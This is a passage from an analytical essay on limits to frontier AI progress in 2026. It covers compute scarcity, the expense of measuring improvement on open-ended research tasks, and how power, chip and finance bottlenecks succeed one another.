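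In the spring of 2026, the supply of compute was a tighter limit than adoption. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry could not buy enough compute to meet demand, despite record investment. Many potential customers have yet to adopt existing models, and You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving. Laboratories can also use new models in their own research without waiting for customers. Slow adoption would therefore probably take a year or more to affect the frontier, and would do so mainly by reducing compute.

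### Measuring progress on open-ended work

Measurement is a third possible limit. If researchers cannot tell which of two versions of a model is better, they cannot reliably improve it. The comparison is easy when a program can check the answers, but models are nearing the maximum score on such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles.

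Models can still improve a lot at open-ended work, but measuring that improvement is expensive. Suppose a new version of a model raises the share of successful research plans from 50 to 55 percent. Researchers would need about 2,100 attempts from each version to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the improvement, according to the formula used for drug trials. If an expert takes an hour to judge each attempt, the comparison requires about 4,200 hours, or two years of one person's work. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number of attempts needed, but an automatic grader could judge all 4,200 in minutes.

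Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The group plans to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real work from its own organisation, according to its *Our latest work*.

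Better measurement would speed up progress directly, because developers could train models on the same grades they use to compare them. But this makes the measurement problem hard to separate from the shortage of data. A reliable grade for a research plan is both a measurement and a piece of training data, so premise 5 covers the problem if "data" includes expert judgments. If the term covers only text and recordings, measurement is probably the most serious omission from the list for open-ended work.

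### Bottlenecks that keep moving

Companies complained mostly about power in 2024 and 2025 and about chips and memory in 2026, and by October the headlines were about money. Anyone who names the tightest limit on AI has to explain why these earlier answers went out of date so quickly. Economists' standard explanation is that a shortage raises prices, which attracts investment that ends the shortage. On this view, none of these bottlenecks is a lasting limit.

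In practice, reports of different constraints overlapped. SiliconANGLE's *The third leg of AI’s infrastructure race isn’t silicon or power* (2026) named capital as the next constraint in April, when laboratories were still rationing compute. The Next Web's *AI’s power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks* names electricity as the binding constraint, at a time when the four largest cloud companies planned to spend about $725 billion in a year. Builders, chip designers and lenders each notice different shortages. Their complaints are good evidence that those shortages existed, but weaker evidence that they slowed progress in frontier AI.

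The record suggests that investment can relieve many physical shortages within a few years, and that a forecast based on one scarce component will soon be out of date. But those shortages may still have slowed progress, because a series of temporary bottlenecks can act as a lasting limit. If each one takes two years to fix and another appears as soon as it eases, supply always grows more slowly than buyers want.

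A shortage of finance is also harder to fix than the earlier shortages, because the fix for those was investment, which itself requires finance. Higher interest rates can draw savings away from other uses, but only up to a point. If AI spending started at 1 percent of world output and doubled every year, it would reach 32 percent after five years, more than the roughly one-quarter that the world now invests in everything. Growth at that pace would have to stop unless AI made the whole economy grow much faster. High prices also can't relieve a shortage of something nobody can sell, such as the results of an unfinished ten-year drug study or an idea that no one has had.

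A credit squeeze could make a chip shortage seem to disappear. Goldman Sachs warns that some of the demand for chips in 2027 and 2028 may never turn into purchases. Chips would then become cheaper for any laboratory that still had cash, but chipmakers would build fewer plants for later years. If chips are easy to buy in 2028, supply may have caught up with demand, or buyers may have run out of money.
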